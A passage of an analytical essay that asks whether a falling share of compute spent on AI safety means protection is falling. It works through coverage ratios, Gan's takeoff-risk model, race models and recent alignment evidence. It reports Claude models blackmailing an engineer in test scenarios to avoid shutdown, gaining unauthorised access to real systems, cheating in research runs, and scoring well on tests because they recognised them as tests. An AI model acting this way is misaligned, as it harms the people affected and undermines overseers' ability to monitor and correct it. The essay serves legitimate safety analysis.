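When hazard estimates differ this much, a developer can report its coverage ratio for a low, a middle and a high estimate. In the earlier invented example, a developer's safety compute grew from 5 to 12 units in a year. Suppose each percentage point of annual hazard without safeguards requires 2 units of effort, and three assessors agree that the hazard tripled during the year but disagree about its size.

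| Assessor | Hazard per year, start to end | Required effort (units), start to end | Coverage ratio, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1 to 3 | 5.0 to 4.0 |
| Middle estimate | 2% to 6% | 4 to 12 | 1.25 to 1.0 |
| High estimate | 8% to 24% | 16 to 48 | 0.31 to 0.25 |

The three assessors' hazard estimates differ 16-fold, so the ratio of effort to estimated hazard can't show whether the effort is enough. But all three find that coverage fell by a fifth, because effort grew 2.4-fold while required effort grew threefold (2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8). The size of the hazard cancels out when they compare two years, so only its growth affects the result.

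The range for the start of the year, 0.31 to 5.0, overlaps almost completely with the range for the end, 0.25 to 4.0. A reader who saw only the two ranges might think the direction of change was unknown, so a developer should publish each assessor's figures for both dates, not just the highest and lowest.

Coverage rose if effort grew by more than every credible estimate of the growth in required effort, and fell if it grew by less than every one. If effort grew 2.4-fold, for example, estimates of 3-fold to 6-fold mean that coverage fell, and estimates of 1.2-fold to 2-fold mean that it rose. If the estimates range from 1.5-fold to 6-fold, the direction is unknown, and the developer should say so instead of reporting the middle estimate.

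A lower hazard estimate can also raise the ratio without any additional work. Suppose the developer adopts a new assessment method at the end of the year, and its middle estimate is 3 percent instead of 6. Required effort falls from 12 units to 6, and the developer can announce that its coverage ratio rose from 1.25 to 2.0. The new method may well be better. But if it would also have halved the estimate for the start of the year, the ratio at that point was 2.5, and coverage fell by a fifth, as it did under the old method. Whenever a method changes, the developer should recalculate earlier years with the new one.

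Readers who trust none of the assessors can still use a break-even hazard, the highest hazard that the developer's effort would cover. At 2 units of effort per percentage point, it rose from 2.5 percent a year at the start to 6 percent at the end. Someone who thinks the hazard is now 10 percent can therefore see that the effort falls short. The break-even hazard does not depend on any estimate of the actual hazard, so a company can't raise it by judging its models less dangerous, though it could do so by claiming that its safety work had become more effective.

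All of this assumes that required effort is proportional to hazard. In Jones's model, each extra unit of effort instead removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. Suppose all of the risk is removable, the acceptable level is 1 percent a year, and each halving of the hazard takes 4 units of effort. Under the middle estimate, required effort rose from 4 units to 10.3 and coverage fell from 1.25 to 1.16. Under the high estimate, required effort rose from 12 units to 18.3 and coverage improved from 0.42 to 0.65. The two assessors agree that the hazard tripled, but the first concludes that coverage worsened and is still sufficient, while the second concludes that it improved and is still insufficient. Readers could trace such a disagreement only if the assessors published the relationship they assumed between effort and hazard along with their estimates.

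## A model of how safety compute reduces risk

The coverage ratios in the previous section depend on an assumed link between safety effort and hazard. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sets out one such link in full. In his model, a developer divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. He calculates how far the safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

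### Compute and capability

The three uses take shares x (capability research), s (safety research) and i (customers), which add up to 1. Total compute K doubles every six months, so K = 2^(t/6) after t months if it starts at 1. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. During it, capability rises at the pace

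dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Better models speed up research, so φ(F) rises tenfold over the period.

In Gan's "full speed" reference case, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability index and about 3 on the second. Halving the share for capability research delays the end of takeoff by only about four months, because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

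### Knowledge and hazard

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

where σ is 0.086 a month and y(s) is a multiplier that equals 1 when safety has 5 percent of compute. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. k(F) is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to e^(−1.03), or 36 percent, of what it would have been.

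Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. Three-quarters of H accumulates in the last three months, as capability rises through the second half of the index. Safety knowledge grows by about 1.3 units in the first 15 months and by only 0.25 in the last three, so the developer relies mainly on what it learned earlier during the most dangerous stage.

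A developer that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger h(F). Without any safety learning, slowing down would only lengthen this exposure.

### Where the inputs come from

Gan notes that these figures are one scenario's judgments, not estimates of any real developer's risk. The 18 months, the 75 percent and a cut to 40 percent under government limits on risk all come from the AI Futures Project's example of a risk ceiling. Gan supposes that a 12-month pause in capability research at the start would have the same effect, and sets σ to match. This choice makes safety research quite productive by assumption. The split of compute at full speed and the returns to safety compute are also his own assumptions.

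### Learning from a share or from an amount

The multiplier y(s) is the most important assumption for comparing absolute and relative measures:

y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning at the reference share of 5 percent needs no dedicated compute, and might come from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling the share to 10 percent raises learning by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent raises learning by half.

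In the formula, the rate of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If safety keeps 5 percent, the rate stays the same throughout the takeoff period, even though safety compute doubles every six months and ends up eight times as large. The pace of capability research, by contrast, depends on the amount xK, so compute growth speeds it up.

This assumption would be reasonable if most safety experiments had to run on the newest model and the compute they needed grew as fast as total compute. A constant share would then be enough for a constant number of experiments. But most of the 477 safety papers and posts described earlier used weaker models or none, which suggests that more compute allows more of at least some kinds of safety research. Gan lists the assumption among his model's limits and tests the alternative in an appendix.

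The alternative replaces the share with the amount of safety compute relative to its starting amount. If safety keeps a constant 5 percent of compute, total compute and safety compute are both four times as large after a year. The learning rate is then ½ + ½ × √4, or 1.5 times its starting value, and it reaches 1.9 times its starting value by month 18. To keep the learning rate at its starting value after a year, safety would need only 1.25 percent of compute. If learning depends on the share, a fall to 1.25 percent would slow it by a quarter.

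The table applies both versions to four plans. Capability research gets 50 percent of compute in every plan, so any extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share. The figures marked † were recalculated from Gan's equations and do not appear in his paper.

| Safety compute over the 18 months | Risk of catastrophe if learning depends on the share | Risk if it depends on the amount |
|---|---|---|
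| Constant amount (share falls from 5% to 0.6%) | 83%† | 75%† |
| Constant 5% share (amount grows eightfold) | 75% | 59% |
| Constant 14.8% share | 58% | 35%† |
| 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52% | 31%† |

In the first two rows, a developer that never adds safety compute ends up with a risk of 83 percent if the share of compute spent on safety matters, and 75 percent if the amount matters. For a developer that adds safety compute as fast as it adds everything else, the figures are 75 and 59 percent. An observer who knew the second developer's safety compute exactly would still need to know which version was true to determine its risk.

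### A better plan with a falling share

Customers lose the same amount of service under the plans in the last two rows of the table, because Gan compares plans under a fixed limit on that loss. The limit is 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Within this limit, the highest constant safety share is 14.8 percent. The best plan that changes the share once starts at 25.8 percent and drops to 5 percent when capability reaches 0.3, around month 12.

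The falling share lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points more than the constant share. Under the same equations, it also uses about 5 percent less safety compute over the whole period. If learning depends on the amount of safety compute, its advantage remains but shrinks to less than 4 points.

Gan also tried plans that could change the shares up to eleven times. The best of these starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts that share at every step until it reaches 5 percent, around month 15. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan starts from a probability of 25 percent instead of 75, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent.

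In the model, early safety research protects every later stage, including the dangerous last months, whereas knowledge gained in month 17 comes too late to reduce about half of the danger. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because they have less compute to give up and the models they use are worse. Under Gan's assumptions, the best plan reduces the ratio of safety compute to customer compute by at least 10 percent a month whenever neither share is at a limit.

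Part of that monthly decline comes from assuming that safety researchers learn the same amount from a given share of compute as total compute grows, even though that share serves more and more customers. If safety learning instead grows with the square root of safety compute, the effects of growth on customers and on learning cancel out. The argument that early knowledge protects more still holds.

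If AI made safety research productive enough towards the end of the takeoff period, the advice would reverse and it could be better to wait. Gan calculates that productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the period for this to be possible, and even that might not be enough. Such a rise is a real possibility, given that he assumes AI makes capability research ten times as productive over the same period.

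The timing of the switch matters less than whether it happens. Switching almost immediately, at a capability of 0.05, gives a risk of 55 percent, and switching very late, at 0.9, gives 57 percent. Both are slightly lower than the risk with the constant share.

The amount of safety compute moves differently from its share of the total. If total compute starts at 100 units, safety starts with 26 units and has about 105 just before the switch in month 12. It then drops by four-fifths, to about 20, and rises to 40 by the end. The safety team finishes with one and a half times its original compute but a fifth of its original share. A critic who saw the cut in month 12 would probably conclude that the company had abandoned safety.

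The plan works only because safety's share of compute starts high. It ends at 5 percent, which is close to the share of Anthropic's compute that probably went to safety research in mid-2026. A developer that starts near 5 percent and lets the share fall resembles the case in the first row of the table, and is not following Gan's advice.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

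Taking the extra safety compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time, because each percentage point of compute moved delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. In the baseline, a point taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

Taking compute from capability research also affects customers, because better models reach them later. They may also have to wait longer for the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. Gan finds that it is better to take safety compute only from customers if they would receive more than about 64 percent of all compute after that period, and to take some from capability research as well if they would receive less. At the 11.5 percent budget the choice makes little difference, since the best plan that also cuts capability research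 lowers the risk by at most 0.9 points more than the best plan that takes all the safety compute from customers.

The source of the safety compute matters more with a larger budget. If customers can lose 69 percent of their services during the takeoff period, the best plan that takes compute only from them leaves a risk of 30 percent. A plan that also slows capability research leaves 21 percent, even if customers could use all the freed compute. In Anthropic's accounts, capability research and other non-customer uses take most of the compute, and Gan concludes from this that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work. That conclusion is uncertain because the accounts group free users and internal use with research.

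### How far to trust the results

The results depend most on how productive safety research is. When Gan cut productivity to a quarter of the baseline and left the dangers unchanged, the risk at full speed was 97.9 percent, and giving safety a constant 14.5 percent of compute lowered it only to 96.8 percent. At one and a half times the baseline, the same share lowered the risk from 51 to 31 percent. A regulator who knew a developer's exact safety share would still know very little about its risk without knowing what the research achieved.

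The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period ends. If the monthly danger from the final model continued afterwards, falling only as knowledge grew, the same 14.5 percent share would leave a risk above 99 percent. Both results reflect the 75 percent starting point more than they reflect real companies, since Gan keeps the dangers fixed and lets the total risk rise.

The advice about timing is more robust than the risk figures. Gan varied the split between the two kinds of danger, how late the danger comes, and the assumed effect of a pause. In every case a front-loaded plan beat a constant share, by 0.5 to 8.5 points, with the smallest gains when he set the starting risk very low. These variations don't test whether safety knowledge builds up as the model assumes. Knowledge about today's AI models may be partly useless for their successors. The baseline leaves that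 out, though Gan allows for it in a separate test.

### How competition changes the safety level

Gan's developer has no rivals and follows whatever plan the regulator chooses, whereas developers in race models make their own choices. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

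A team that loses still prefers a safe winner to a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, a winner with safety level s expects a payoff of s, and each loser expects (1 − e) × s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for teams that don't mind losing to 1 for teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected utility would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity e of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4.

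More teams make the race closer. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead over the second team is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster is therefore 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also find that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other.

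The model predicts that competition lowers the level of safety, but it has no budgets, so it doesn't predict how the amount of safety effort changes as budgets grow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds resources that firms split between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. In that paper's model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, both the share and the amount going to safety fall.

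More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. In a small market, AGI is worth reaching even after allowing for the risk, and extra resources can make it safer because firms can increase both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. The same growth in budgets can therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, so a rising amount of safety effort is ambiguous evidence of better protection.

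### When compute gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the role of compute explicit. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. If X_p is the compute for performance and X_s the compute for safety, then

performance = B × X_p^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

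A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how effectively extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Substituting the first formula into the second shows that if a developer multiplies all its compute by c and keeps the shares the same, the odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

Let α and β both be ½, and suppose that compute quadruples while safety's share stays constant, so safety compute also quadruples. If θ is ½, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent, and a developer that had a 90 percent chance of avoiding one now has a 93 percent chance. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 29 percent and the same developer's chance drops to 86 percent. To keep the odds constant in the second case, safety compute would have to grow eightfold while performance doubles. The exponent b from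 the section on capability is θ/α, which is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Developers also change how they split their compute when its price changes. Jensen and colleagues calculated these choices numerically for many combinations of inputs instead of proving a theorem. For identical developers, they find that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced models.

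Jensen and colleagues do not report how safety's share of compute changes, but it follows from their equations that when each developer independently risks causing a disaster, cheaper compute lowers that share exactly when it makes the systems safer. A developer adds safety compute until another dollar of it would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. The safer its system already is, the less danger remains to remove, and the smaller the share of compute it gives to safety.

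For example, suppose two identical developers consider a disaster as bad as winning is good, and α, β and θ are all ½. If compute becomes cheap enough to raise each one's chance of avoiding a disaster from 90 to 95 percent, these equations imply that the share of compute each developer uses for safety falls from 46 to 26 percent, while the amount grows 48-fold. When θ is above α/β, safety's share rises as the systems become more dangerous. The example is artificial because it needs compute to become 87 times cheaper, but it describes self-interested developers in competition, for whom one might expect a falling share to be a bad sign.

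In the model, subsidies can also increase the risk of disaster. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the weaker developer catch up makes the race closer, and both developers skimp on safety. But a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety.

### Racing under a fixed safety share

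In all three race models, developers choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this point about the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A model with a single choice can't show whether a share should fall over time. Gan's second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies his equations for knowledge and hazard to a race among three developers. Each picks one share of compute for capability research and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. The race rewards early arrival, and each developer counts only the third of its added danger that falls on itself.

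In Gan's model, developers respond to a higher required safety share by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. When a rule raises safety from 5 to 25 percent of each developer's compute, developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave no compute for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction.

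The safety share can also stay the same while the risk changes enormously. The following results all keep it at 5 percent.

| Developers | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under the best common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

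Slower developers are safer in this model because safety knowledge depends on both the share of compute spent on safety and how long developers spend it. Five percent of compute for 69 months produces almost four times as much knowledge as 5 percent for 18 months. The first row is an extreme case, since developers would have to keep doubling their compute for almost six years while doing almost no capability research. The model's developers also don't care about income from customers. A real company that gave up its customers to race faster would soon struggle to pay for its compute, so the model probably exaggerates how fast companies would race.

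## Whether a falling ratio shows a fall in protection

In Gan's race model, developers with the same safety share face very different risks, so a share alone can't show how well people are protected. Critics who cite a falling ratio usually mean that protection has fallen, though, and they can argue for this from three premises:

1. Safety effort grows more slowly than some denominator, such as total compute.
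2. With unchanged methods, the effort required to hold risk steady would grow at least as fast as that denominator.
3. Better methods, which get more protection from each unit of effort, do not close the gap.

Suppose that over a year safety effort grows by a factor of a, the denominator by d, and required effort by r if methods stay the same. If better methods make each unit of effort q times as effective, required effort grows only by a factor of r/q, and the coverage ratio (safety effort divided by required effort) changes by a factor of aq/r. The three premises are that a is less than d, r is at least d, and q is less than r/a. If all three are true, protection has fallen, because the third makes aq/r less than 1.

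The hypothetical developer's safety compute grew 2.4-fold while its total compute grew fourfold. If the effort required with unchanged methods also grew fourfold, its methods had to become 4 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.7, times as effective to maintain the same coverage.

### Choosing a denominator

When the denominator grows fast, a critic can easily show that safety effort lags behind it, but will struggle to show that required effort keeps up with it. The invented developer's safety effort grew faster than its number of users, which rose 1.5-fold, so the ratio of effort to users did not fall and the critic's argument does not apply. Its task horizon grew eightfold, far more than its safety effort, but the critic must also show that required effort grew at least eightfold. Under the power law for required effort, this requires an exponent of at least 1.

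Critics can avoid this problem by comparing safety effort directly with the effort required, since comparing it with total compute is at best a shortcut to that. Suppose required effort would have tripled with unchanged methods, but better methods made each unit of effort 1.1 times as effective. The developer's 2.4-fold growth in effort is then equivalent to 2.64-fold growth, and coverage falls by 12 percent, even though required effort grew more slowly than total compute.

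Anthropic's figure for safety's share of compute covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's metrics, Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not directly reflect total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

This affects the level of the share but not its trend, as long as the kind of safety work stays the same. If safety work always needs a tenth as much compute as other research, the tenth cancels in a comparison of two years. But if researchers who used to read transcripts begin running thousands of AI agents, safety's share of compute could rise even if their number and their concern for safety don't change.

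### Better alignment and higher stakes

Some people doubt that competition lowers protection at all. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A separate model scores the results. Scores for misbehaviour fell sharply in 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but not xAI.

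Rinehart bases his optimism on the ideas of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies have to search for safety and often learn only afterwards whether a precaution helped. Each correction makes the next one easier. Stopping the search because the next step might be dangerous therefore prevents societies from learning how to manage the danger.

Ten days earlier, in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak had drawn a less cheerful conclusion from similar trends. He agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but he thinks the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Models still cheat and deceive, and hostile users can still manipulate them. Developers also have to align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, while alignment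 research has traditionally studied one model in one conversation.

Rinehart and Barak agree that models misbehave less often on tests. Rinehart calls it an open question whether the rate is falling fast enough, and Barak says it isn't. Anthropic's own agents show why a falling rate may not settle the question. In August 2026, its live monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家, or over 20,000 actions in a month, some of them probably false alarms. If better alignment halved that rate while agents made ten times as many decisions, the system would have to block five times as many actions. Each action could also do more damage if the agents had access to more important systems.

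The test scores may exaggerate the progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent, and this only partly corrected for the problem. Sonnet 4.5 may still have been better aligned than its predecessors, but by less than the scores suggested.

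Events since Rinehart's article mostly support Barak. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that the agent in its own hacking incident was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards but had not fixed them.

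Rinehart could answer that Wildavsky's method allows for mistakes and depends on correcting them. The models were deliberately being run without their cyber safeguards, and Anthropic changed its practices within weeks. This is a fair defence of trial and error, but the defence holds only while the errors are small enough to recover from.

A better argument for optimism is Barak's observation that alignment kept improving after people could no longer reliably supervise the models. He sees little sign of models scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others, and the human work need not grow with the number of agents. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends only the 50 or so most urgent to people.

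This makes protection depend on the monitors, which may be losing some of their evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers will probably need more tools that inspect a model's internal activity, which adds to the required effort.

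Barak has the better case on autonomous agents. Their number, reach and ability to evade monitoring are all growing, which is a good reason to think the safety effort they require is growing quickly. But this is not evidence that required effort grows as fast as total compute, and for bad advice in ordinary conversations it may well grow more slowly.

### Knowledge that everyone can reuse

Better methods could close the gap even if required effort grows quickly. A safety method is information, so a developer can use it without leaving less for others. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, for example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their specification, a statement of how a model should behave, before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. The paper and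 code are public, so other developers can use the technique without repeating the research.

Suppose five developers each spend 10 units on different safety problems and publish everything. Each can draw on 50 units of work, though it spent only 10. If four of them stop publishing, the fifth can draw only on its own 10 units, but every developer's safety share stays the same.

Knowledge also accumulates, but a ratio compares one year's effort with one year's compute or capability and leaves out what researchers learned earlier. In the next table, safety effort grows 20 percent a year, while total research effort starts at 100 units and doubles each year. Each unit of safety effort adds one unit of knowledge. All figures are invented.

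| Year | Safety effort | Safety share | Knowledge if none is lost | Knowledge if half is lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 6% | 22 | 17 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 3.6% | 36.4 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 1.3% | 74.4 | 35.1 |

Safety's share falls by 87 percent, yet safety knowledge grows more than sevenfold if none of it becomes useless, and 3.5-fold if half of it becomes useless every year. This growth is a serious objection to inferring danger from a falling ratio, and part of the reason the best plans in Gan's model reduce safety's share over time.

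The critic's best reply is that accumulated knowledge can't indefinitely make up for effort that grows more slowly than need. When no knowledge is lost, the accumulated stock more than doubles between the first and second years but grows by only 39 percent between the fourth and fifth. If the pattern continued, its growth would approach 20 percent a year, the same as the growth in effort. If the knowledge needed started at 10 units and doubled every year, it would reach 40 units in year 3, when only 36.4 would be available. Accumulation helps most when a field is young or the problem has a fixed size.

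### How far alignment training carries over

Knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next only to the extent that old methods work on new models. With Claude 4, one of Anthropic's methods lost much of its value. Nearly all of that family's training to avoid harm consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, which had worked well enough for chatbots. But when testers put the new models in fictional scenarios as agents, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

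*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of trials across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the transcripts also had the AI reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent. But training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

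The next experiment used a much less similar kind of training, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this had the same effect as the 85 million tokens used earlier, and the model also did better in a broader audit. A developer that measured safety effort by the amount of training data would have recorded a 96 percent cut, even though the smaller dataset produced the better model.

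Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave well also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, although the stories did not target the test scenarios. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harm. Adding tool descriptions to the model's ordinary safety training helped it behave better as an agent, even though it never needed the tools.

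These results are good evidence that better methods can make safety effort much more effective. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, however, and they say their methods may become less effective as models become more capable, although they have seen no sign of this so far.

In December 2026 Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a less encouraging assessment: alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training improved little beyond behaviour on the test. The kinds of training that did carry over may be exceptions. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence of what a particular method can do, but they used older models. Lindsey's later judgement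 is probably better evidence of what alignment training usually achieves.

It also matters how far training has to carry over. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a program to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is an easy test, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is a hard one. Training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well while "running the world" is closer to the hard test. Going from giving advice in a chat to resisting blackmail as an agent is a real but much smaller step.

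evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes a similar view. It describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, while its author remains very worried about future ones. Someone can therefore accept all the good results so far and still think that the returns to today's methods will collapse when models change enough.

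### Who benefits from automation first

AI labour could raise the returns to safety effort more than any single method could. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, trained models and tested the results. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score it closed, and excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

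On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic treats the experiment mainly as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

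Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The method used just over 2,000 training examples and was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's usual procedure. But the tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

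Testing has benefited too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of matching the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, at getting around its weapons classifiers. The deadline was January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system and judged in October 2026 that it had met the goal. A count of human testers would not show this improvement.

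The critic can reply that automation helps capability research sooner or more than it helps safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. It scores five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked, with higher scores for work that AI can speed up more easily. The weighted average is 6.45 for capability research and 5.21 for safety research.

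Much of the difference comes from how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked, where capability areas average 7.5 and safety areas 3.4. But safety research is less limited by compute, scoring 8.1 against 4.5 on that factor, so additional AI workers can contribute more to it.

The forecast is weak evidence because its scores are partly one person's judgement after about a week's work and partly the judgement of AI models, and its weights are uncertain. But its main conclusion doesn't depend on a precise weight for the compute factor, which would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, before safety research came out ahead.

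If the forecast is right, it matters a great deal whether capability research or safety research speeds up first. In one of its scenarios, capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and safety research does so only in 2032. Over those two years, capability research would make about 20 years of progress at the old pace, and safety research about two. A company could change the order by giving its safety researchers a new model a month before applying it to capability research, and safety researchers could do so by turning more of their problems into ones with measurable results. Petri, which Rinehart praises, is a step in that direction.

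IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In the July week when safety used about 6 percent of research compute, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes. The two categories may overlap, because agents can do safety research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI's contribution to AI research could make AI progress accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. In the paper's model, it would if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, which is below that threshold, but the effect seems to be getting stronger.

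A safety share would not reflect a productivity gap of this kind. Suppose each index point makes capability research 9 percent more productive and safety research 4.5 percent more productive (the second figure is invented). A gain of 15 points would then make capability research 3.6 times as productive and safety research 1.9 times as productive. A developer that kept safety's share of compute constant would produce only slightly more than half as much safety research per unit of capability research as before.

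There is direct evidence that Claude can improve scores on known alignment problems, but it is narrow, since these are the kind of problems with good feedback. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, and this estimate covers what the company achieves in AI research as a whole. There seems to be no comparable estimate for safety research, and METR found that none of the tests models designed for it were useful. This favours the critic for now, though better automated safety research could quickly change that.

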